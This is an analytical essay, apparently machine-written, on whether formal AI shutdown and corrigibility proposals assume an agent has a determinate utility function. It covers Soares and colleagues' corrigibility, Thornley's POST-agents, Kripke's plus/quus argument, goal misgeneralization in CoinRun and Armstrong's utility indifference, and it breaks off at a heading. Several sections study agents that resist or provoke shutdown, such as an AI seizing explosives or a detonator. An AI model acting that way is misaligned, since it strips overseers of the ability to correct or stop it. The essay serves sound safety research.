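# Do formal proposals for AI shutdown presuppose a determinate utility function?

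## The shutdown problem and the language of preference

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that is capable enough to interfere with its own off switch but leaves it alone. An agent here is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of some goal, such as a robot that fetches coffee or a program that browses the web and runs code for a user. The problem does not arise for weak agents. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no means of stopping anyone from turning it off, so what it wants, if it wants anything, does not matter. An agent's wants start to matter once it can copy itself to another server or talk its operators out of pressing a button. Most formal work on the problem describes those wants in terms of preferences, lotteries and utility functions, which economists and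 decision theorists developed to describe people. It is far from obvious whether these tools fit a trained neural network.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its original formal statement. The paper defines an agent as corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and studies the shutdown button as a simple case. The programmers have written a function U_N, a first attempt at specifying their own goals that may well contain mistakes, and another function, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They must combine these into a single function U that meets five requirements. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to cause it. It must lead the agent to build helpers and successors only if they also obey the button. Otherwise,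 the agent should maximise U_N.

Thornley gives a shorter version. He asks for an agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, (2) does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and (3) otherwise pursues goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the problem in the same three parts. The competence condition is included because, if the only shutdownable agents are useless, developers may well choose to build useful agents that nobody can shut down.

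The shorter list omits the demand about successors. More importantly here, Soares and colleagues place their demands on a utility function, which they assume somebody writes, while Thornley places his on what the agent does. Soares and colleagues already suspected that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, though they could not say what would replace it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, omits the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. But the ban addresses a worry raised by Soares and colleagues that an agent that wants people to press its shutdown button, and can't reach it itself, might deliberately do harm to make them press it.

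### Why an ordinary maximiser interferes

An expected-utility maximiser assigns a number to each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and takes the action with the largest sum. Suppose that carrying on with its task is worth 100 to such an agent, and that people will press the button with probability one half. Before they decide, the agent can lower the chance of a press to one quarter or raise it to three quarters, but either effort reduces the value of carrying on to 90. Whether it does either depends on the value it attaches to shutting down after a press.

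| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Pay to make a press less likely | Pay to make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 117.5 | 172.5 |

At 10 the agent tries to stop people from pressing the button, at 200 it tries to get them to press it, and at 100 it leaves the decision to them. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* works through gambles of the same form, using a gambler in a casino to make the point that the result isn't specific to buttons or AI. The result follows from maximising an expected value.

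The safe range is narrow, too. With the probabilities above, the agent leaves the button alone if shutting down is worth anything between 70 and 110. If interfering loses the agent 1 unit of utility instead of 10, the range shrinks to between 97 and 101, and it narrows towards exactly 100 as the loss approaches zero. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that, however much utility an action loses, the agent will take it if it makes a press less likely and the value of shutdown is low enough, or if it makes a press more likely and that value is high enough. The safe range also shifts, because the value of carrying on changes with the agent's prospects.

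An agent can resist shutdown without having a utility function. In the simplest of Thornley's theorems, the agent has only preferences. Thornley assumes that the agent gives up nothing by trying to influence the button and does not care about such attempts in themselves. He also requires the agent to meet some conditions of consistency and to think one step ahead. The main condition is Better Chances, under which an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher probability of X and a lower probability of Y. The agent then reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and tries to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The theorem assumes far less than a utility function, but it still requires a fact about which of the two the agent prefers.

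An observer can also predict that an agent will resist shutdown without knowing the agent's goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an example from Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a state it can never leave, which represents shutdown. Because only the rooms offer further options, the best policy for most of the goals the agent might have is to avoid shutdown. This result is about agents that have a definite goal unknown to the observer, so an agent with no definite goal is a different case.

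Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind prove less than people take them to. An agent's goals might include respect for what people ask of it, in which case staying switched on would serve some of its goals and go against others. A request to shut down is also evidence that something will go badly wrong if the agent carries on. He compares his dog, which would rather eat what it has picked up on a walk but drops it when he asks. These seem fair replies to anyone who claims that every capable agent will resist, but they concern the content of the agent's goals. An agent that prefers complying with a request to defying it has preferences over longer histories that begin with the request, and a theorist can write a utility function over those histories as easily as over cups of coffee.

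### Preferences, lotteries and numbers

Decision theorists begin with outcomes, the things that a choice may lead to. In Thornley's work on shutdown, an outcome is a trajectory, which is one possible complete life of an agent, described as a sequence of states and actions that ends in shutdown. A trajectory's length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent that is unsure what will happen chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. One lottery might give a short life with probability 0.3 and a long one with probability 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory, took the probabilities in lotteries to be objective chances, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Thornley takes them to be the agent's own beliefs, or more exactly the beliefs that we can model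 the agent as having. A claim about what his agents prefer therefore depends on a claim about what they believe.

A preference ordering ranks the options as better, worse or equal for the agent. Thornley builds it from one relation, weak preference, meaning "at least as good as". The agent prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and not Y to X. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent. If it weakly prefers neither to the other, it has a preferential gap. Preferences without any gaps are complete. Indifference and gaps look alike until one option improves slightly. For example, a traveller may be unable to choose between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains. If she picks the sea as soon as the hotel there adds a free breakfast, she may well have been indifferent. If she still cannot choose, she has a gap.

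A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. The expected utility of a lottery that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Not every pattern of preference allows such a function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that four axioms guarantee one. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, names them, and in plain terms they come to this:

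- Completeness: the agent has no preferential gaps between lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Independence: it weakly prefers X to Y exactly when it weakly prefers a mixture of X with some other lottery Z to the same mixture of Y with Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good for it as Y.

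If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. This function is unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

The numbers in a utility function come from choices between gambles. Suppose a robot prefers bringing coffee to bringing tea, and bringing tea to bringing nothing, and we assign 1 to coffee and 0 to nothing. By Continuity, the robot finds some gamble between coffee and nothing exactly as good as tea for certain. If that gamble gives coffee with probability 0.7, then tea gets 0.7. Assigning 30 to coffee, 24 to tea and 10 to nothing would predict all the same choices. Any such rescaling preserves the ratios between differences, so the difference between coffee and tea is always three sevenths of the difference between tea and nothing.

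So a utility function has no natural zero or unit, and this immediately affects the proposal by Soares and colleagues. On its own, U_S encodes the same preferences whatever numbers it assigns to shutting down and failing to shut down after a press, as long as shutting down gets the higher number. But when the programmers combine U_S with U_N, the choice of numbers, shown in the left-hand column of the table above, determines how the agent trades off shutting down against carrying on. The agent's ranking of ways to shut down and its ranking of ways to carry on are not enough to fix this rate of exchange. Programmers who write U can pick a rate, but someone who wants to infer it from an existing agent also needs to know how the agent chooses between gambles that mix the two.

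A bare ranking of outcomes contains even less. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that any complete and transitive ranking of countably many outcomes has a utility function, which can be extended to lotteries by taking its expected value. This is fine for a designer but arbitrary as a way of interpreting an existing agent. Utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 for coffee, tea and nothing give the same ranking as 1, 0.1 and 0, but a robot with the first set would choose a certain tea over an even chance of coffee or nothing, while a robot with the second would take the gamble.

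The same work holds that an agent needs complete and transitive preferences to choose actions at all. That looks mistaken, at least about completeness. An agent with a preference gap between two options can pick one at random, which is what Thornley wants his agents to do. Completeness is also open to question as a standard for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), in a companion article on rivals to expected utility theory, counts incommensurable goods among four major challenges to the theory. If Thornley is right that complete preferences tend to make a useful agent care about when it shuts down, it might even be worth designing agents with gaps.

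### Three senses of having a utility function

The theorem assumes that an agent has preferences but does not specify what having them requires. People who attribute a utility function to an AI system can mean quite different things by it.

In these proposals, a utility function may be a component that programmers wrote into the system, in which case one can find the agent's goals by reading its specification. The agent in *Corrigibility* is specified to select whichever action maximises U. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent by a utility function over histories, a model of the environment and a discount on the future. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an older design by Martin and colleagues in which shutdown has zero reward and every other state has a negative reward, so an agent with full knowledge of its environment heads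 straight for shutdown.

Or they may mean a description that fits the agent's choices. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers merely act as if they maximise expected utility and need not calculate it. Thornley mostly talks about artificial agents in this way. In his 2024 paper, saying that an agent wants something can be shorthand for saying that it acts like it wants it, as MuZero acts like it wants to checkmate its opponent. His 2025 paper explicitly treats preference as a pattern of behaviour. An agent that prefers X to Y always chooses X, while an agent that lacks a preference sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y. Such a description can be true of very simple machinery. For example, a vast table that pairs every situation with the action a devoted coffee-fetcher would take would fit the same utility function as the coffee-fetcher.

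The table lacks an inner state that causes its choices the way a person's wish for coffee sends her to the kitchen. Having such a state is the remaining sense, and probably the one most people have in mind when they ask what an AI system "really" wants. A system can also meet this sense without meeting the descriptive one. It might have a definite goal but pursue it so clumsily, or with so many interfering habits, that its choices break the axioms and no utility function fits them.

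In reinforcement learning, nobody writes a utility function into the agent. An automated process lets a neural network act, scores the results with a reward function, and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The reward function is part of the training code, not the agent's utility function, and the finished network would keep acting if the programmers deleted that code. Thornley leaves the reward function out of his formal model because he is modelling an agent's behaviour after training. Good scores also do not show that the network has adopted the reward function as its goal. Thorstad, discussing a model by Krakovna and Kramar, explains that many reward functions can recommend the same behaviour in the situations that training covers but different behaviour in others. He does not think that training is equally likely to instil each of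 these, since networks generalise from the situations they have met, but the less likely ones remain possible.

The component sense therefore does not apply to an agent of this kind. The descriptive sense may apply, to the extent that the network's choices come close to satisfying the axioms, which researchers can test. The inner-state sense may also apply, but that is a hypothesis about the network's workings, and its choices alone cannot establish whether it is true. Some philosophers go further and argue for goal indeterminacy, the claim that no fact determines which of several goals an agent has, which would be a worse problem than not knowing the fact.

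Three proposals for the shutdown problem use this vocabulary. Stuart Armstrong devised utility indifference, which he and his co-authors examine in *Corrigibility*. It adds a correction to the agent's utility function so that the agent expects equal utility whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down, and which does useful work because people make that work the way to get shut down. Thornley's POST-agents (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) rank trajectories of the same length but have no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

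These designs seem to require different things of an agent: a utility function with numerical values that can be added to, a single goal, and a pattern of preferences with deliberate gaps. A design that needs a utility function might need one that programmers write, one that fits the agent's choices, or one that drives those choices. For a trained network, which of these the design needs, if any, determines whether there is anything for the design to act on.

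## How an agent's behaviour can leave its goal open

A record of an agent's choices, however long, fits more than one goal. This is true even though a description that fits those choices looks easier to find than anything else people may mean by the agent's utility function, since anyone can watch an agent choose. Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He was writing about what people mean by their words, but his argument applies with little change to what an agent wants.

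### Plus and quus

Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who tells her that she should have answered 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is a different function, quaddition. In the notation of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*,

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

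Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic asks which fact about her mind or behaviour makes it true that she meant addition by "plus". He accepts that 68 and 57 make 125 whatever anyone means by the word, and he grants her perfect recall and full access to all such facts. Kripke has no doubt that the sceptic's hypothesis is false, but he argues that if it is false, something must make it false, and that it is surprisingly hard to say what.

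She could say that she was following a procedure, which was to add two numbers by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. The sceptic then suggests that by "count" she meant "quount", which differs from counting only in cases she has never encountered. The sceptic can give the same reply to any further rule she uses to explain the last one.

A better answer appeals to what she would say as well as what she has said. On the dispositional view, she means addition because she is disposed to give the sum of any two numbers people ask her about, including numbers new to her. This rules out quaddition, since she is not disposed to say 5. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. So the sceptic proposes another function, skaddition, which agrees with addition for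 every pair of numbers small enough for her to have any disposition to add them. It yields 5 for all other pairs, so her dispositions fit skaddition as well as they fit addition.

The dispositionalist can idealise, and hold that a person would give the sum if she had enough time and memory. Kripke thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the ideal conditions are physical ones, such as a brain stuffed with extra matter, nobody has any idea what she would say, and she might well go mad. If they include her carrying out her intentions about very large numbers, they assume the intention that the sceptic asked about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports a reply by Simon Blackburn. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although nobody can get it there, so perhaps dispositions cover more cases than Kripke allows. Paul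 Boghossian answers that the glass could break there without any change in its nature, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add very large numbers. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but this doesn't show that she has the potential to become world champion as she is.

Kripke also objects that people make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong, but if her dispositions fix what she means, she means some other function, for which 28 is the right answer. Jared Warren has tried to repair the dispositional view by counting only the answers she is stably disposed to give when she is clear-headed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the sceptic can still say she means something else and makes a mistake every time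 she gives the sum. Kripke's deeper objection is that dispositions are facts about what she will say, while what she means settles what she ought to say.

For artificial agents, the problem of mistakes is probably more serious than the problem of finitude. A goal that differs from the intended one only in situations the agent could never reach would do no harm. But anyone who wants to identify an agent's goal has to decide which of its actions are mistakes.

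### The agent that ran past the coin

A desire resembles a rule in that some states of affairs satisfy it and others do not. For a trained agent, the training cases take the place of the woman's past sums, and two goals that agree on all of them can still differ on other cases. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies Kripke's argument to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so its training always covers a limited range of contexts. Its designers can steer it towards addition by building in an inductive bias, a tendency to learn one rule rather than another from the same data. But this does not give it the ability to follow rules in general.

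Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced an early example with much simpler agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which in training always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies. Throughout training, running to the end of the level had earned the same reward as fetching the coin.

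The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply running right. To find out, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Yet the agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward and so guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates peaked just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. So the reward was for coins, the critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and the actor went right. Running right seems the best candidate for the agent's goal, but only if we decide that the actor's moves count for more than the critic's estimates.

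The same researchers rewarded another agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Its goal might have been to reach yellow things, with the other trips being mistakes, or it might also have had a weaker goal of reaching lines. They rewarded a third agent only for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, even though half were useless. Its training had left open whether it would seek keys as a means of opening chests or for their own sake. An agent that avoids being switched off might likewise do so as a means to something else or for its own sake.

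Even so, these results support a much weaker conclusion than the sceptic's. The agents' behaviour in training left their goals open, but later tests narrowed the possibilities considerably. More varied training also changed the outcome. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of each level could then find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin in the altered levels without receiving any reward information there. These findings are what one would expect if there were a fact about the agent's goal that its trainers had not yet discovered.

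### When an observer knows the whole policy

Suppose, then, that an observer had run every possible test. A policy is a complete account of what an agent does in each state of its environment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, and ask whether it reveals what the agent wants. They describe the agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes whatever biases and blind spots the agent has. A pair (p, R) fits the policy π if

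p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

A robot that always leaves its off switch alone may want to comply with its operators and be good at getting what it wants. It may instead want to stay on but always choose the worst possible means of doing so. Or it may want nothing and simply follow fixed habits. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every state.

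We cannot use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its exact opposite if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, which is a standard way to make Occam's razor precise. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds next to nothing to the program. By this measure, the robot that wants to stay on and plans backwards is barely more complex than the one with neither part reversed, though most people would dismiss its description as needlessly complicated.

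Some of the strange pairs may even be simpler than the sensible one. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself, because one short instruction (apply p to R) turns the pair into the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a pair that is close to this minimum. Its reward is 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for every other action, and its planner always chooses the highest immediate reward. This pair only restates the behaviour, whereas a pair that people would find reasonable also has to record how biased the agent is in each situation, which takes a longer program.

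Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a computer language in which the instructions above are short. They were interested in people's preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent with a policy. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these.

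If all the pairs predict the same behaviour, it matters which is right only when someone changes the robot. But people who infer a reward function usually mean to do something with it, such as giving it to a better planner or adding a term to it. With a better planner, a robot whose goal is to comply would become more obedient, while one whose goal is to stay on would begin to guard its switch. The possible loss is also large. For any policy chosen without knowing the true reward function, there is some reward function, consistent with all the evidence, on which that policy falls short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

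### Two rewards with one best policy

Assuming that the agent plans perfectly rules out the strange planners, but its goal remains somewhat ambiguous. Part of the ambiguity is that the utility numbers can be rescaled harmlessly, and the rest is less obvious.

In reinforcement learning, programmers sometimes add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Let Φ, the potential, assign any number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor, the number by which each further step into the future shrinks a reward. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

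γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. The policy that was best before is still best. To see why, take γ = 1 and add up the extra rewards along a path. The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving it, so everything in between cancels, and what remains is the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If every final state has potential 0, this comes to the same amount for every path from a given start, and a constant cannot change which path is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Apart from rescaling, any other change to the rewards may make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

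An agent takes two steps, from a start state to a middle state and then to an end state. Reward function R gives 0 for the first step and 10 for the second. Φ is 6 at the middle state and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 1. Adding the extra rewards to R produces R′.

| Step | R | Extra reward | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 | 6 |
| Middle to end | 10 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 10 |

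Both functions total 10 on this route, so under both it is better than a direct route worth 7. Now suppose that someone stops the agent at the middle state, a possibility nobody allowed for when writing down the rewards. If we value the interrupted run by adding up the rewards collected so far, it is worth 0 under R and 6 under R′. If the agent learns that people stop it there half the time, the route is worth 5 on average under R and 8 under R′, so the direct route is now better under R, but this one is still better under R′. If the agent had to take this route, removing the risk of a stop would be worth up to 5 under R but only up to 2 under R′.

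The two functions agree if the model includes the stop from the outset, as a state with potential 0. Moving from the middle state to the stop then gives a reward of −6 under R′, which cancels the 6 the agent has already collected, so the interrupted life is worth 0 on both functions. The example is therefore consistent with the theorem, and someone who has watched how the agent deals with stops could tell which function fits. The difficulty arises when the only evidence is the agent's behaviour in a world without stops. People who train an agent on its task and then wonder how it will treat its off switch are roughly in this position.

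A difference in expectations can also look like a difference in rewards. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives extra rewards computed from a potential function over states with one that receives no extra rewards but starts with different estimates of the value of its actions. If the starting estimates match the potential, both learners make the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

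Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour have commonly added assumptions until only one reward function fits the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) instead describes how much each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward function. How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is used for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone who only needs it to compute a best policy can use any function with the same best policies as the true one. R and R′ are interchangeable for planning a journey without stops, but not for deciding how much the agent should mind being stopped.

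### What else might settle the goal

Perhaps something other than behaviour settles what an agent means or wants. David Lewis answered the sceptic partly by appealing to the world, where he thought some properties are more natural than others. Green, for example, is more natural than green-until-2100-and-blue-afterwards. Adding is a way of going on as before, whereas quadding means doing something different once the numbers get large, so Lewis called quadding "worse by a disjunction". On his view, the correct interpretation of a speaker gives her words the most natural meanings that fit how she uses them. Applied to agents, this rules out goals such as collecting coins until 2100 and avoiding them afterwards. It helps less with CoinRun, where coins, walls and directions all seem natural enough.

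The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections to Lewis. One, from Boghossian, is that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another is that people seem to know what they mean without first working out which interpretation is the most natural. Neither objection looks very damaging here, because an agent's goals mostly concern ordinary things, and people can install an off switch without relying on the agent to know its own goals.

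Philosophers who take this line usually add a principle of charity, which favours interpretations on which the agent is by and large reasonable. Charity rules out the interpretation on which the robot wants to stay on and always picks the worst means. It is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If such principles are part of what it is to have a goal, as Lewis's view suggests, an agent has whichever goal they select. If they are only habits of interpreters, two people with different habits could attribute different goals to the same agent and neither would be wrong. There is another reason to doubt that a trained network is a backwards planner, since training favours high scores and a perverse goal would earn them only if an equally perverse planner happened to cancel it out.

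Causal theories of content hold, roughly, that a state is about coins if coins reliably cause it. Boghossian classes them with the dispositional view, and they have the same problems. In CoinRun's training levels the coin was always next to the end wall, so any reaction to one was likely to be a reaction to both. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen most affected the critic's estimates, and the wall stood out at least as much as the coin. A causal theorist may well conclude that the high estimates were about the wall. But someone who insists that they were about coins can say that the critic was mistaken when it gave high estimates in levels without a coin at the end, and causes alone do not show which of an agent's reactions are mistakes.

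The most direct approach is to look inside the network. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model prompts that listed two to four small jobs, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found that the model encoded which job came next in the outputs of 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier in a text to the current position. Given only those outputs, a separate run of the model could describe the coming job about 60% of the time when they were taken at the end of the preceding line, and about 90% of the time when they were taken a few word fragments before the job began. When the researchers transplanted the outputs from a Python program into a C++ program, the model did the same job there up to 96% of the time.

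Someone who observes only a policy lacks this evidence. The state precedes the action, helps cause it, and has the same effect when the model needs different code to do the task. The task therefore seems partly separate from how the model carries it out, as the reward function is from the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's description. A transplant would not change the behaviour of a planner that acted the same way whatever its goal. But the prompt spelled out the tasks, and Sen Sharma and colleagues think that the model keeps re-reading them from the prompt instead of retaining them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what goals a model has, if any, when nobody has told it what to do.

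An internal state also needs interpreting. One that leads a model to check short words for palindromes might be about palindromes, or about a property that differs from being a palindrome only in words longer than anyone has tested. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call a related problem granularity. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They argue that the problem arises both in watching behaviour and in probing internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure objectively whether an agent is directed at a goal. This conclusion seems too strong. One can always describe a goal more finely, but that doesn't show that all the candidate descriptions fit equally well. An experimenter could find out, for example, whether the mouse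 would run after a new piece of cheese in place of the old one.

An agent's internal states can also help researchers interpret its mistakes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a navigation task in which researchers extract the agent's map of its surroundings from its internal states, then judge its moves against both that map and the real layout. An agent that walks into a dead end because its map is wrong can then count as heading for its goal.

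### Unknown or indeterminate

An agent's goal can be unknown without being indeterminate, which would mean that there is nothing to know. Nobody knew whether the CoinRun agent would run through the wall until someone tried it, but its network already contained whatever made it run on. Kripke's sceptic argues for indeterminacy, because he grants all the facts in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann grant the observer the agent's policy and a preference for simplicity but leave out how the agent works inside, so their theorems don't rule out that its internal workings determine its goal.

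If Kripke's argument shows that no fact makes it true that the woman meant addition, it also shows that no fact makes it true that programmers meant one thing rather than another by the functions they wrote, or by the word "shutdown". Kripke called the idea that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". A critic who wants to use the argument against neural networks in particular therefore has to find something that people have and networks lack.

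Kripke's own solution lets us say that the woman means addition if her answers agree often enough with those of a community whose members correct one another. According to *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of judgements about a fixed set of cases. The difference is real but looks like one of degree, at least for models that developers keep correcting and retraining.

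It is easier to believe that an agent's goal is only partly indeterminate. A robot may definitely prefer bringing coffee to bringing nothing, because its behaviour, its workings and every sensible interpretation agree on this, while there is no fact about how it ranks a kind of stop unlike anything in its training. Call a utility function admissible if it fits all the facts that are supposed to fix the agent's goals. If these facts are only what the agent did in training, R and R′ are both admissible. If they include how it would react to a stop, at most one of the two is admissible, and evidence from inside the network or principles like Lewis's may narrow the set further. Where all the admissible functions agree, as they do about coffee, the agent has a definite preference. If several remain after all the facts are taken into account, and they differ by more than scale, its goal is to that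 extent indeterminate.

An agent's behaviour can be clear even when it has no determinate goal. A network's weights and input determine its output, apart from any randomness its developers add, and after someone presses the shutdown button, the agent either stops or carries on. But there may be no fact about which goal it was pursuing. Goal indeterminacy therefore threatens a shutdown proposal only where the proposal infers behaviour from goals or requires someone to change the goals. Three questions help to find those places.

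1. Must someone supply a utility function? If programmers write one and the system really runs on it, doubts about what trained networks want do not arise. But where nobody has written a function, the proposal has nothing to work on until somebody provides one.
2. Must the agent's choices fit some ordering for the guarantee to hold? This requires less than a utility function. Experiments on language models' preferences can test for such a pattern, and the guarantee lapses if the choices are too erratic to show one.
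3. Does the guarantee hold on every admissible utility function? If it does, nobody has to know which function is the agent's, or even whether there is a fact about it. If it holds on some and fails on others, then an observer who merely doesn't know the goal faces a risk that better evidence could reduce, whereas if the goal is indeterminate, no amount of evidence about it will establish the guarantee.

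## Utility indifference: correcting a given utility function

Utility indifference changes an agent's utility function so that the agent gains nothing by influencing whether people shut it down. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with an AI whose motivations people do not fully know. They hope it will cooperate, but they want to be able to destroy it if it doesn't, so they set up explosives and someone keeps a finger on the detonator. This is little protection against a very intelligent AI, which would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If the AI did not care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to do this.

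One could make an AI indifferent between being destroyed and successfully defecting by giving both outcomes the same utility. But Armstrong points out that anyone who knew the utility of defection would want to set it to zero or minus infinity immediately. He wants a method that works when the utility function is too complicated for people to follow.

### Armstrong's construction

Let u be the AI's utility function, which assigns a number to each possible world. Let X be an event with two outcomes, 1 and 0, such as a quantum measurement, and connect the explosives so that they almost certainly go off if X = 1. Now sort the worlds in which X takes place into groups, so that all the worlds in a group have the same history up to X. In each group E, some worlds have X = 1 (call them E₁) and the rest have X = 0 (call them E₀). U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of these two sets, weighted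 by probability. The new utility function v is the same as u except in worlds where X = 1, where

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Subtracting U(E₁) removes the utility the AI expected if X came out as 1, and adding U(E₀) gives it the utility it expected otherwise.

The proof of indifference is short. Write V for averages of v. In E₀ nothing has changed, so V(E₀) = U(E₀). In E₁ the two correction terms are constants, so

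V(E₁) = U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀).

If X = 1 has probability p, the value of the whole group is pV(E₁) + (1 − p)V(E₀) = U(E₀), which does not depend on p. Nothing the AI learns before X can change this, because the worlds in a group are indistinguishable until then, so any evidence from before X rules out all of them or none.

The AI will not spend effort disabling the explosives either. Disabling them changes only what happens if X = 1, which the correction cancels, while the effort lowers the AI's expected utility if X = 0. But this indifference lasts only until the AI observes X. Within E₁, v differs from u by a constant, so an AI that saw X = 1 and still had time to act would try as hard to survive as it would under u. The method therefore works only if the AI can't escape the explosion.

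People probably can't sort possible worlds into the right groups. The AI would be much better at it, though Armstrong admits that leaving the job to it is potentially dangerous. He shows that the AI can start with coarse groups, using one correction for two histories it can't yet tell apart and refining this later without making its earlier calculations wrong. If people understand a cruder version of the utility function, they can use it to check whether the averages for X = 1 and X = 0 match.

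A utility function has no natural zero or unit, so it would be a serious flaw if the result depended on which version of u one started with. It does not. Replace u by au + b, where a is positive, and both averages change in the same way. In worlds where X = 1, the corrected function becomes

au + b − (aU(E₁) + b) + (aU(E₀) + b) = av + b.

In all other worlds v equals u, so the corrected function is av + b there too. It therefore encodes the same preferences as v.

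### No single correction fits every agent

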